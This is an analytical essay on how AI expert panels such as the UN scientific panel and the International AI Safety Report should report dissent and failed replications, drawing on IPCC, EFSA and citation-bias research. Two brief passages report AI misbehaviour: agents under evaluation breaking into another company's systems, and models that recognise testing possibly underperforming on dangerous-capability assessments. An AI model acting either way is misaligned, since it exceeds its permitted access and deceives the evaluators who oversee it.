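# How expert assessments of AI capabilities should represent dissent and failed replications

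## Expert panels on AI and the claims they assess

An expert assessment is a report in which an appointed group of experts summarises existing research for decision-makers. On artificial intelligence, governments rely mainly on the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and on the International AI Safety Report. What a minister or official learns from these reports depends heavily on which results the experts include and how they describe them.

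In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report and described its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Within a week the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer objected, in flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, that the panel had left out published contrary results on how well AI models find software flaws. By his count, those results had been public for three of the four months the panel spent drafting.

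### The two bodies

The panel's founding document is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted that August as resolution 79/325. It provides for 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, no UN employee may serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The disclosure rule matters because members come from the private sector as well as from universities and civil society. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial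 Intelligence Panel*.

The 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two Co-Chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Between then and publication on 1 July, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel has to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested parties, so its deadline was the first Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July.

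The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is collectively responsible for the text of its report. UN officials support the panel's work but do not review or approve its findings, and the three people who helped with drafting and editing took their instructions on substance from the panel. In a disclaimer, the panel describes the content as a broad consensus and adds that it expects no member to endorse every point. Members may therefore disagree with parts of the report, but the disclaimer does not identify which members or which parts.

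Besides its annual report, the panel issues thematic briefs when it sees a need. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first on 21 September 2026. That brief, released as an "advance unedited version", covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second brief came out in November and covers how countries can build AI expertise without training the largest models themselves. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises it. The next annual report is to inform the next Dialogue, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027. The same page carries the executive summary of the July report in six languages and the full text in English and French.

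The International AI Safety Report is older and involves more people. It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present called for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names over 100 contributing experts. A team of just over 30 wrote the text and jointly had full discretion over its content. An Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one of its members (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Bengio chairs the project and has "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

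The writers also had far more time than the UN panel. Planning began in February 2025, the writers considered evidence published before December 2025, and the International AI Safety Report (2026) was published on 3 February 2026. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then read a consolidated version. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers, so companies whose products the report assesses could comment before publication, and the writers decided which comments to act on. An outside specialist who knew of a contrary result had a formal opportunity to raise it. The UN panel mentions no such review when describing its own process, and says its preliminary report lays the ground for wider consultation with external experts. This is understandable because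 the panel had only four months, but it makes omissions more likely.

The Safety Report team publishes shorter Key Updates between full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explains that the field moves too fast for one publication a year.

The two bodies overlap, so when their reports agree, a reader should not count that as two independent findings. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report several times, including for its warning that assurance about the safety of AI systems depends largely on the goodwill of the companies that build them.

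### Kinds of capability claim

Much of what both groups publish consists of capability claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do, how reliably, at what cost, or compared with what. Evidence that settles one kind of claim may be irrelevant to another.

The simplest kind of claim is the existence claim, that a system did something at least once under stated conditions. The UN panel, for example, reports that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems solved five of the six problems in a setting that resembled the competition, and that setting is part of the claim. One well-documented success is enough to establish an existence claim, however many other attempts failed.

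Reliability is how often a system succeeds. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the leading systems at over two hours on a set of software and reasoning tasks, meaning that the systems completed 50% of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. In the full edition four months later, they wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. These statements can both be true, presumably because they are based on different success rates. Quoting the two-hour figure without the 50% makes the claim much stronger.

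A claim that one system does something others cannot, or does it better, is comparative. flyingpenguin reads the UN panel's passage on software vulnerabilities as making such a claim, by implying that only the most advanced models could have found certain flaws. Evidence for a comparative claim has to include the other systems' results on the same task, because one model's result does not show what the others can do.

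Trend claims describe how fast a capability is changing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel adds that, if this rate continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. This projection assumes that the rate will hold, so a critic may accept the measured rate but reject the projection.

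The last group of claims concerns real-world effects, or what happens once people use the systems. The UN panel contrasts a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data showing effects close to zero on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different outcomes under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers one narrow age group, and studies of different people can produce different results even if institutions have no effect.

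Drafters make errors when they treat evidence for one kind of claim as support for another. The most common error is to infer usefulness or risk in practice from test scores. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap", since performance on tests before release does not reliably predict either.

### Elicitation, reproduction and replication

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that, without external tools, the best model on one competitive programming benchmark (a standard set of test problems) solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. Those figures are weak evidence of how the same model would perform with tools. More computing power during use also raises accuracy, because the model can work through more intermediate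 steps before it answers. For such reasons, the UN panel holds that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone.

Weak elicitation makes a system look less capable than it is, so a low score can be due to insufficient effort by the tester as much as to the model's limits. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and the UN panel warns that such a model might lower its performance on assessments of dangerous capabilities, with or without being instructed to.

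The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent computational results with the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question and have each gathered their own data. A team that reruns a developer's benchmark with the same questions, code and model is attempting a reproduction, while a team that writes new questions to test whether the model really has the skill is attempting a replication.

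The distinction matters in AI because of contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers, a reproduction will return the same high score and appear to confirm the result, while a replication with new questions may expose the memorisation. Bengio and colleagues describe an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, in which models' output matched up to 35% of the benchmark text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. They also cite a finding that the performance of reasoning models fell by as much as 65% when researchers only rephrased the questions.

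Computer scientists have used these words the other way round. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* explains that the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, once used "replicability" for an independent group getting the same result with the original authors' materials, and "reproducibility" for a group doing so with materials it developed itself. The association's later definitions, quoted in *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, swap the two and are close to the National Academies' usage. Critics outside academia use the terms even more loosely. Ottenheimer calls work by AISLE, a security company, a "reproduction", but AISLE gave the flaws in question to eight different models, so it was testing the comparative claim rather than rerunning the original test.

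A failed replication is a replication whose result is inconsistent with the original claim by some stated criterion. If one study finds that a model completes 60% of a set of tasks and a second study, with new tasks, finds 52%, the second has failed to replicate the first only if the difference exceeds the margin the researchers allowed for. Dissent is broader and includes any reasoned disagreement with a finding, whether in the published literature or from a member of the panel. It does not require new data, because a critic may accept every number in a study and still argue that the numbers do not support the conclusion.

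### Why evidence about AI is unusual

The company that built an AI system usually decides who may examine it, whereas in most sciences the object of study stays available. A chemist who doubts a result, for example, can buy the compound. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. When a model first appears, the only evidence is often developer evidence, meaning results published by the company that built or sells the system or by its partners.

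Access can also change from month to month. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then launched it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. While such limits last, most outside researchers cannot attempt a reproduction, so the absence of failed replications in that period is not evidence that a claim is sound.

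Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the exception. Nobody can recall them after release. Bengio and colleagues count this as a risk because it makes misuse harder to prevent, but it also lets researchers return to exactly the same model years later. Tests involve a similar trade-off. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent contamination, which makes the scores more trustworthy but stops outsiders from rerunning the test.

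Results also go out of date quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of some 2,500 expert-level questions, the best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025. Less than a year later, the UN panel gave the top score as 45%. For software tasks, the effect can be roughly estimated from the doubling times that the panel cites. The UN report was published in July, seven months after the Safety Report's cut-off for evidence. If the length of task that systems can manage doubles every seven months, a figure from the cut-off date was too low by a factor of 2 by then. If it doubles every four months, the factor was about 3.4.

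Contrary results also go out of date. A 2024 study in which a model failed at a task may be correct about that model but a poor guide to what systems can do now. If the original claim was about that same model, though, the study is still just as strong evidence against that claim.

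## What the rules require panels to report

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel works under a rule that mentions failed replications. Both have broader duties that may cover them, and how strongly a critic can argue that they do depends on the exact wording. The International AI Safety Report is explicitly required to address disagreement among experts. The UN panel has little beyond its own description of its task.

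### The UN panel's mandate

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly's guiding principles include independence and "scientific credibility and rigour". On the opening page of its July 2026 report, the Panel presents "consensus and disagreements" as part of its mandate, but the phrase does not occur in the resolution.

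The resolution contains no rule on contrary evidence, minority views or corrections. The panel may, but need not, consult outside experts informally. Candidates for membership must commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and review, with scientific independence and integrity. This commitment covers how members work but does not specify what the report should contain.

The Assembly's terms bind the panel, because the Assembly created it and can change or end its work. The phrase "consensus and disagreements" is the panel's reading of those terms. The reading is sensible, since a rigorous synthesis of disputed research would have to mention the dispute, but the panel could drop the phrase from its next report without breaching the resolution. A critic can therefore fairly say that the panel fell short of its own description of its job. To say that it breached its mandate,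 the critic has to argue from "synthesizing" and "rigour", which both leave a lot to the panel's judgement.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, read the panel's mandate as explicitly requiring it to document disagreement, and object that the report offers "a smoothed broad consensus" instead. Their legal reading is too strong, but their practical complaint doesn't depend on it. They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions when members disagree, how it handles minority positions and how much agreement it counts as consensus. Dignum is hardly an opponent of the panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

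In May 2025, three months before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the panel's reports include dissenting opinions in footnotes. The proposal would also have let an advisory council change the wording of reports by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. The scientists would then have lost some control over the main text.

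If the panel leaves out a contrary result, the Assembly has only general ways to respond, and they would not get a particular passage corrected. A government could raise the omission in the dialogue between the Co-Chairs and the Assembly's members, which takes place up to twice a year. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

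### The International AI Safety Report's principles

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, sets out the Safety Report's duties. Under the eighth principle, reports should state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". Because this covers experts who did not write the report, a published failed replication is within its scope even if no contributor accepts the result. Writers also have to explain why experts disagree, so a bare citation is not enough.

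Other principles say that writers should evaluate evidence objectively and impartially, be open about their sources and about contributors' interests, and acknowledge the limits of what they cite. Writers should also cite only high-quality sources, although the drafters accepted that some would not be peer-reviewed because the field moves so fast. A writer could exclude contrary results under this last principle, for example by leaving out a critic's blog post on grounds of quality. To be impartial, the writer would have to hold the developer's announcement of the original result to the same standard.

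A separate procedure covers disputes inside the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The Chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus, and if they cannot, the Chair decides. Members who still disagree after seeing a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedure does not give the writers this option.

It is less clear how much of this applied to the second edition. The drafters limited the dispute procedure to the two versions of the first report, and wanted the whole document reviewed before any further ones. The UK government (2025) says the first full report followed the agreed principles and procedures. Officials updated the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) in July 2025, while the second edition was in preparation, and the page still presented the 2024 document and its option to note dissent.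 This suggests the government regarded the rules as current, though nobody seems to have formally readopted them. In the introduction to the second edition, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but do not say there which points.

The principles also use "should" throughout, and the Chair makes the final decision on content. Failing to follow the principles would depart from agreed good practice but have no stated consequence.

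### The IPCC and its review editors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, has much more detailed rules. Under its procedures, as amended in October 2013 (IPCC, 2013), the scientists who write a chapter, called Lead Authors, should point out "disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical backing and give the relevant arguments. An annex on the Lead Authors' duties also requires them to record views that do not fit the consensus but are "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid".

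These two thresholds differ, since a single careful study may be valid long before it has significant support. In AI, where a contrary result often rests on one group's tests, the choice of threshold may decide whether the result appears at all. The annex is worded more strongly, since Lead Authors "are required" to record valid views but, under the main text, only "should" identify well-supported ones. A drafter who borrows from the IPCC should therefore use validity to decide whether to mention a result, and the amount of support to decide how much space it gets.

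The IPCC also normally assigns each chapter two to four review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. They must ensure that authors properly consider all substantive comments and that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately in the text". If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them. They also submit a written report to the governments' session. After a report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. Neither the UN resolution nor the 2024 principles for the Safety Report create a post comparable to that of review editor.

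Under the IPCC's separate rule for formally approving reports, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded" (IPCC, 2013). The IPCC's members are countries, so this rule mainly protects governments that object to a text. Scientific differences go into the scientific document, as appropriate, and differences on policy or procedure go into the record of the session.

The IPCC's experience shows that detailed rules can fail in practice. The Asia chapter of its Fourth Assessment Report stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. That was wrong, and the UN and the IPCC asked the world's science academies to review the IPCC's procedures. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traces the error through the published comments. Six experts had read the section in the first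 draft without criticising it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out a contradiction between two neighbouring sentences, but the writing team left the text unchanged. Another, the hydrologist Hayley Fowler, doubted that the statement was true of the large glaciers in the west of the region and cited papers with different findings. The team replied that it was "unable to get hold of the suggested references" and would consider them for the final version.

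Two of the papers were peer-reviewed articles reporting that some glaciers in the Karakoram range were growing. The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so. The rules already required review editors to ensure that controversies were reflected in the report. But the drafts of the Fourth Assessment Report drew 90,000 comments, an average of a few thousand per chapter, and the authors had a tight schedule. The review committee therefore recommended that review editors pick out the most significant comments and that authors answer those in detail.

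The InterAcademy Council said that all reasonable views deserve consideration, but that authors need not give them equal weight or even describe them fully, and that which ones to mention is "a matter of professional judgment". It worried that authors would use that judgement to favour their own opinions, since some of the people it consulted said that chapters did not always cite views the Lead Authors rejected. It therefore said that authors should have to document that they had considered a range of views. A chapter could, for example, cite every paper the team had considered and explain how the team reached its conclusions.

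The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures in response to the review. In the 2013 version, authors must consider the range of views but do not have to document that they did. The published comments and replies partly make up for this, although they only cover contrary results that a reviewer happened to raise.

A contrary result left out of a report is hard to add later. The IPCC's correction protocol covers errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. Nobody may use it to register a difference of opinion, or to add sources the report did not cite unless those sources bear directly on such an error. Fowler's papers would qualify because the glacier statement was false, but a failed replication that only made a plausible claim less certain probably would not.

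### Rules in food safety, cancer research and national advice

Most of the other well-known rules cover a narrower kind of disagreement. Article 30 of the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the law that set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), deals with official bodies that reach different scientific conclusions. The 2002 wording requires EFSA to watch for such differences from an early stage and contact the other body to make sure both have all the relevant information. If a substantive difference with a national authority remains, the two must cooperate, in the words quoted by EFSA, "with a view to either resolving the divergence or preparing a joint document". That document must be public and set out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. EFSA also keeps a list of all such cases.

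Article 30 is binding law, so it is stronger than anything that applies to the AI panels. It is also narrower, because a failed replication by a university or a company would not trigger it. The original article set no deadline. Jutta Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, suggested six months for a joint report where EFSA and another body cannot resolve their differences, in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*. Anyone who relies on Article 30 today should check the consolidated text of 1 January 2026. An equivalent for AI would require the UN panel and the Safety Report team to explain any conflict between their findings. At present they can publish different figures for the same capability without explaining the difference.

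The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judges whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. Under the preamble it revised in 2019, a working group whose members interpret the evidence in significantly different ways should summarise each interpretation in its evaluation, with the scientific reasons for it and an indication of how much support it had. Readers learn more from this than from a note that some members disagreed.

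At the US National Academies, a committee member who cannot accept a finding may add a dissenting statement to the report. The Academies also keep review independent of the people who run a study. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council reported that a separate committee of about 30 academy members oversaw reviews, with staff from outside the units that produce reports. The Council considered the IPCC's arrangement weaker because the co-chairs responsible for preparing a report also chose its review editors.

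British scientific advisory committees follow the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), and individual committees set out their chairs' duties. In draft terms of reference, the Committee on Toxicity (2020), which advises the government on chemical risks, makes its chair responsible for giving "unorthodox and contrary scientific views" a fair hearing and for ensuring that the report accurately reflects "any significant diversity of opinion among the members". The FSA Science Council, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, gives its chair almost the same instructions. The UK government's *Review of the code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* calls the code "a guidance document", so it does not have the force of law. However, according to the UK government, members of the Committee on Toxicity commit to following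 it when they are appointed.

| Body | What it must report | Who checks | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | A rigorous synthesis of existing research; disagreement only by the panel's own account of its mandate | The panel itself | No stated consequence; the UN General Assembly can question the Co-Chairs and reconsider the terms of reference |
| International AI Safety Report | Where and why experts disagree; differing views of advisory panel members who want them noted | The Chair, with comments from reviewers | No stated consequence; the Chair has the final say |
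| IPCC | Opposing views with significant support; valid views that do not fit the consensus | Two to four review editors per chapter | Review editors report to governments, which can withhold acceptance |
| EFSA | Substantive differences with another official body | EFSA and the other body | A breach of EU law, though the article sets no penalty |
| IARC | Significantly different interpretations within the working group, with reasons and degree of support | The working group | No stated consequence |
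| US National Academies | A member's dissent, if the member wants it published | A review committee separate from the study | The Academies can hold the report back until review is complete |
| UK advisory committees | Significant differences of opinion among members | The committee's chair | A departure from guidance, which members may have undertaken to follow |

### Citing, explaining and recording

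People who discuss these rules often treat three duties as one: citing a conflicting study, explaining it, and recording a panel member's disagreement. Suppose a report states that an AI system reads chest X-rays as accurately as radiologists, and that a later study at another hospital found that it made many more mistakes. The panel cites the later study by naming it alongside the claim. It explains the study by also saying what the researchers tested, how their result conflicts with the original, and whether the panel still stands by the claim. It records a member's disagreement by noting that someone on the panel does not accept the passage.

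A panel can fulfil any of these duties and neglect the others. A unanimous panel has no disagreement to record but may still need to cite several failed replications. If members agree on every study but disagree about how long a trend will last, even a complete reference list would leave out their most important dispute.

Citing a study is the least demanding of the three duties and the easiest to satisfy without informing anyone. The UN panel cites its sources by number in square brackets, often several at a time. If one of those numbers referred to a contrary study, most readers would wrongly assume that the study supported the sentence.

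The British and American rules on dissent protect members, so readers learn about a contrary result through them only if a member takes it up. Article 30 requires an explanation only of conflicts between official bodies. Of the rules in the table, only the eighth principle of the Safety Report and the IPCC's instructions to Lead Authors clearly require a panel to explain disagreement in the outside literature. They are therefore better models for getting failed replications into AI assessments than any rule on minority statements.

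### Whether the mandate implies a duty to cite failed replications

flyingpenguin's complaint about the UN panel depends on an argument that is easy to state. The panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreement. A failed replication is evidence of disagreement about a claim. So if the panel repeats the claim and knows of the failed replication, it has to cite it.

This is a weak legal argument, because the Assembly never used the word. It is much stronger as an argument about what the panel has promised its readers, and the Assembly's request for rigour also gives it some support. A panel that reports a result but omits a known failure to replicate it has synthesised only part of the existing research.

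Panels have to report only the results that directly test a claim they have chosen to make, so how much they have to report depends on the number of claims in the report and hardly at all on the size of the literature. No report can cite everything, as the InterAcademy Council accepted even for the IPCC, whose reports are far longer. But if there is room for a claim, there is usually room for a clause saying that another team could not confirm it. If there is no room, the panel can weaken the claim or leave it out.

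A better argument for leaving out some failed replications is that they are poor work, and mentioning them would give critics an easy way to cast doubt on sound findings. The IPCC excludes blogs and social media as sources, and accepts industry reports only if its authors take extra care to check them. A panel on AI could hardly exclude blogs, because so many results in the field first appear in company posts. It can instead judge a replication by its methods and apply the same test to the original study. It may then leave out a replication because it was badly designed, but not merely because of where it was published.

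The other reply is that a panel has less time for a preliminary report, and the dates do support this one. The IPCC normally allows eight weeks for expert review and at least eight more for the second round, which includes governments. The panel published its report 17 weeks after its first meeting, so it could not have run a review that long and written the report as well.

Lack of time is a good excuse for missing a contrary result but a poor one for omitting a result the panel already knew about, because adding a sentence takes minutes. A panel that has had no time to look for contrary evidence should also make more cautious claims, since it cannot know how well a finding has held up. For the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the excuse is also temporary, because the panel promised to update the report progressively through the year and can still add what it missed in July.

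A panel therefore has a duty to cite a failed replication only if it knows of the replication, the work is sound, and the replication tests a claim the panel makes. The panel should also explain the result if it would change how a reader understands the claim. It is harder to establish whether the UN panel broke this duty than flyingpenguin allows. The contrary results had been public for three months, so the panel could have found them, but this doesn't show that anyone on it had read them. A panel can settle such questions in advance by publishing a record of its search, as systematic reviewers do when they follow the PRISMA reporting guideline.

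## How leaving out contrary results misleads readers

A reader who sees only the studies that support a claim will usually trust it too much. How much they overtrust it depends on how informative the studies are and whether they suspect that some are missing.

### A worked calculation

Suppose a panel claims that an AI system finds software flaws more reliably than older tools do, and a reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. Five teams have tested it. Three got favourable results and two got unfavourable ones. Assume that a study comes out favourable 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Assume also that the studies are equally good, test the same system, and have independent errors.

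Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio for each result, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A favourable study multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one by 3/7. With all five studies, three favourable and two unfavourable, even odds become (7/3)³ × (3/7)² = 7/3, a probability of 70%.

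If the panel drops the two unfavourable studies and the reader takes the other three for the whole record, the odds that the claim is true become (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The reader then believes the claim has a 7% chance of being false, when the chance is 30% on the full evidence.

A reader who knows that two unfavourable studies are missing can include them in the calculation and return to 70%. More often, a reader suspects that a panel leaves out unfavourable results but doesn't know how many. Suppose this reader thinks the total number of studies is equally likely to be three, four, five, six or seven, whether or not the claim is true. The chance of getting exactly three favourable results, averaged over those five possibilities, is about 27% if the claim is true and 13% if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then about 2.1 to 1, a probability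 of 68%. In the extreme case, the panel could have found three favourable studies whether or not the claim was true, so the reader learns nothing from seeing them.

| What the reader sees and knows | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five studies | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Three favourable studies, with no suspicion of selection | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| Three favourable studies, knowing that two unfavourable ones are missing | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
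| Three favourable studies, knowing that the panel omits unfavourable ones but not how many | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| Three favourable studies that the panel could have found whatever the truth | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The percentages depend on the assumptions. If the studies are weaker, coming out favourable 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, a reader would give the claim a 60% chance of being true after seeing the full record and a 77% chance after seeing only the selected one.

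Whether the studies are independent matters more. If the three favourable studies all report the same test by the developer, they should count as one, and the estimate from the full record is then just 30%. A reader who sees only those three studies and assumes they are separate tests will still arrive at 93%.

Suspicion of selective reporting also hurts honest panels. If only three studies exist and all are favourable, readers can justifiably be 93% confident, but those who suspect selection will be only 68% confident. The panel can close that gap only by showing what it looked for and what it found.

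### How contrary results disappear from the literature

Many contrary results are already missing from the published literature when a panel starts work. The best measurements of this come from medicine, because drug companies must register in advance any trial they intend to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers can therefore compare the published trials with all the registered ones.

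De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, traced 105 antidepressant trials through publication and citation. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but only 25 of the negative or questionable ones were. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Another ten had abstracts that presented the result favourably, and one had no abstract but claimed a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. Only four of the 77 published trials plainly reported that the drug had done no better than a placebo. Other researchers cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, an average of 92 citations against 32.

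*Reporting bias in medical research* summarises an earlier analysis by Turner and colleagues, which covered 74 of the same trials. In the journals 94% of them appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51% positive, and the published trials overstated the size of the drugs' effect by 32%. Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* (Driessen and colleagues, 2015) found that 13 of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health had produced no publication. Adding the missing data cut the estimated benefit of therapy over control conditions from 0.52 to 0.39 standard deviations, although the unpublished trials supplied only six comparisons.

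De Vries and colleagues regard both treatments as effective, so selective reporting here exaggerated a real benefit. The citation gap they found may exist partly because positive trials tended to appear in more prominent journals. The problem has also shrunk. All 25 of the trials completed in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones, which de Vries and colleagues think may be due to growing pressure to register trials. AI developers generally have no duty to register their tests in advance, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

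Published contrary results may still go unread. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements. Four papers with original data supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each.

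All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which together found no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients. Nobody rebutted these papers. Later authors ignored them or, in one case, misreported the findings. Three articles cited a paper as confirmation even though it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

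Review articles did much to mislead readers, which should worry anyone who drafts an expert assessment. Four reviews by one research group appeared in 95% of the citation chains that supported the claim. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also acknowledged the critical data, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the most authoritative.

Greenberg selected one claim from his own specialty, so his figures do not show how common such distortion is. He also had to judge what each citation meant, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. Other fields show the same tendency, sometimes much more weakly. In research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal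 Cancer* describes a case closer to Greenberg's. A network built from 51 follow-up studies of a lung operation contained only two citations of an article that questioned whether the operation worked.

### What happens after a failed replication

A failed replication can go unmentioned when later work cites the original paper. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers whose experiments had been repeated by three large projects in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. In a sample of citations made after the failed replications, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

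The papers that failed to replicate were already cited more than the others before the replications, so the gap doesn't show that failing to replicate attracts citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to interesting results, but they could not test this. It matters more to a panel that only 12% of later papers citing a failed finding mention the failure. Someone who learned about the finding from one of these papers would probably not hear that it had failed to replicate.

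Researchers disagree about whether citations fall after a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change, and Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little evidence of a change across 95 replications. But Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared 228 papers with their own earlier citation trends and estimated a 14% drop, from about 24 citations a year to 21. The drop grew over time.

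Clark and colleagues probably have the better evidence on this point. They calculated that reliably detecting an immediate drop in citations with their method takes about 100 papers that failed to replicate, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only 40. But Clark and colleagues could not rule out other causes of the drop, such as wider criticism of psychology's methods. Even if their estimate is right, the original papers still received 86% of the citations they would otherwise have had.

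Citation counts include both favourable and critical citations. To separate them, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, read the articles that cited the original studies in four prominent cases. The replications had 23 to 211 times as many participants as the originals and found effects close to zero. For facial feedback, the idea that people's expressions influence their emotions, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78% of the total after the replication. For a classic 1998 study of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control wears it out, they fell just two points, from 79% to 77%. By 2019 only 18% of the articles that cited the ego-depletion study also cited the replication.

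Some of those authors may have had good reasons for not citing the replication. The replicators had used a modified, computer-based task from a 2014 study, and defenders of the original findings dispute what the replications show. The 2014 study had only 36 citations, but more than 88% of the articles that cited it also cited the replication, which suggests that researchers may take more notice of a replication when it plainly tests the study they are citing. Even so, of 60 articles that cited both an original study and its replication and still favoured the original, only 31 gave a reason. Hardwicke and colleagues chose just four cases and could not separate the effect of the replications from other events.

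How the original researchers react also seems to matter. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* describes experiments in which people's belief in a finding dropped sharply once its authors conceded that new data had invalidated it. A panel that reports a failed replication could usefully add whether the developer accepts the result.

These studies show that a frequently cited result may have failed to replicate years ago. Panel members who gather their evidence from reference lists and earlier reviews will tend to miss the failed replications that those sources left out.

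### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

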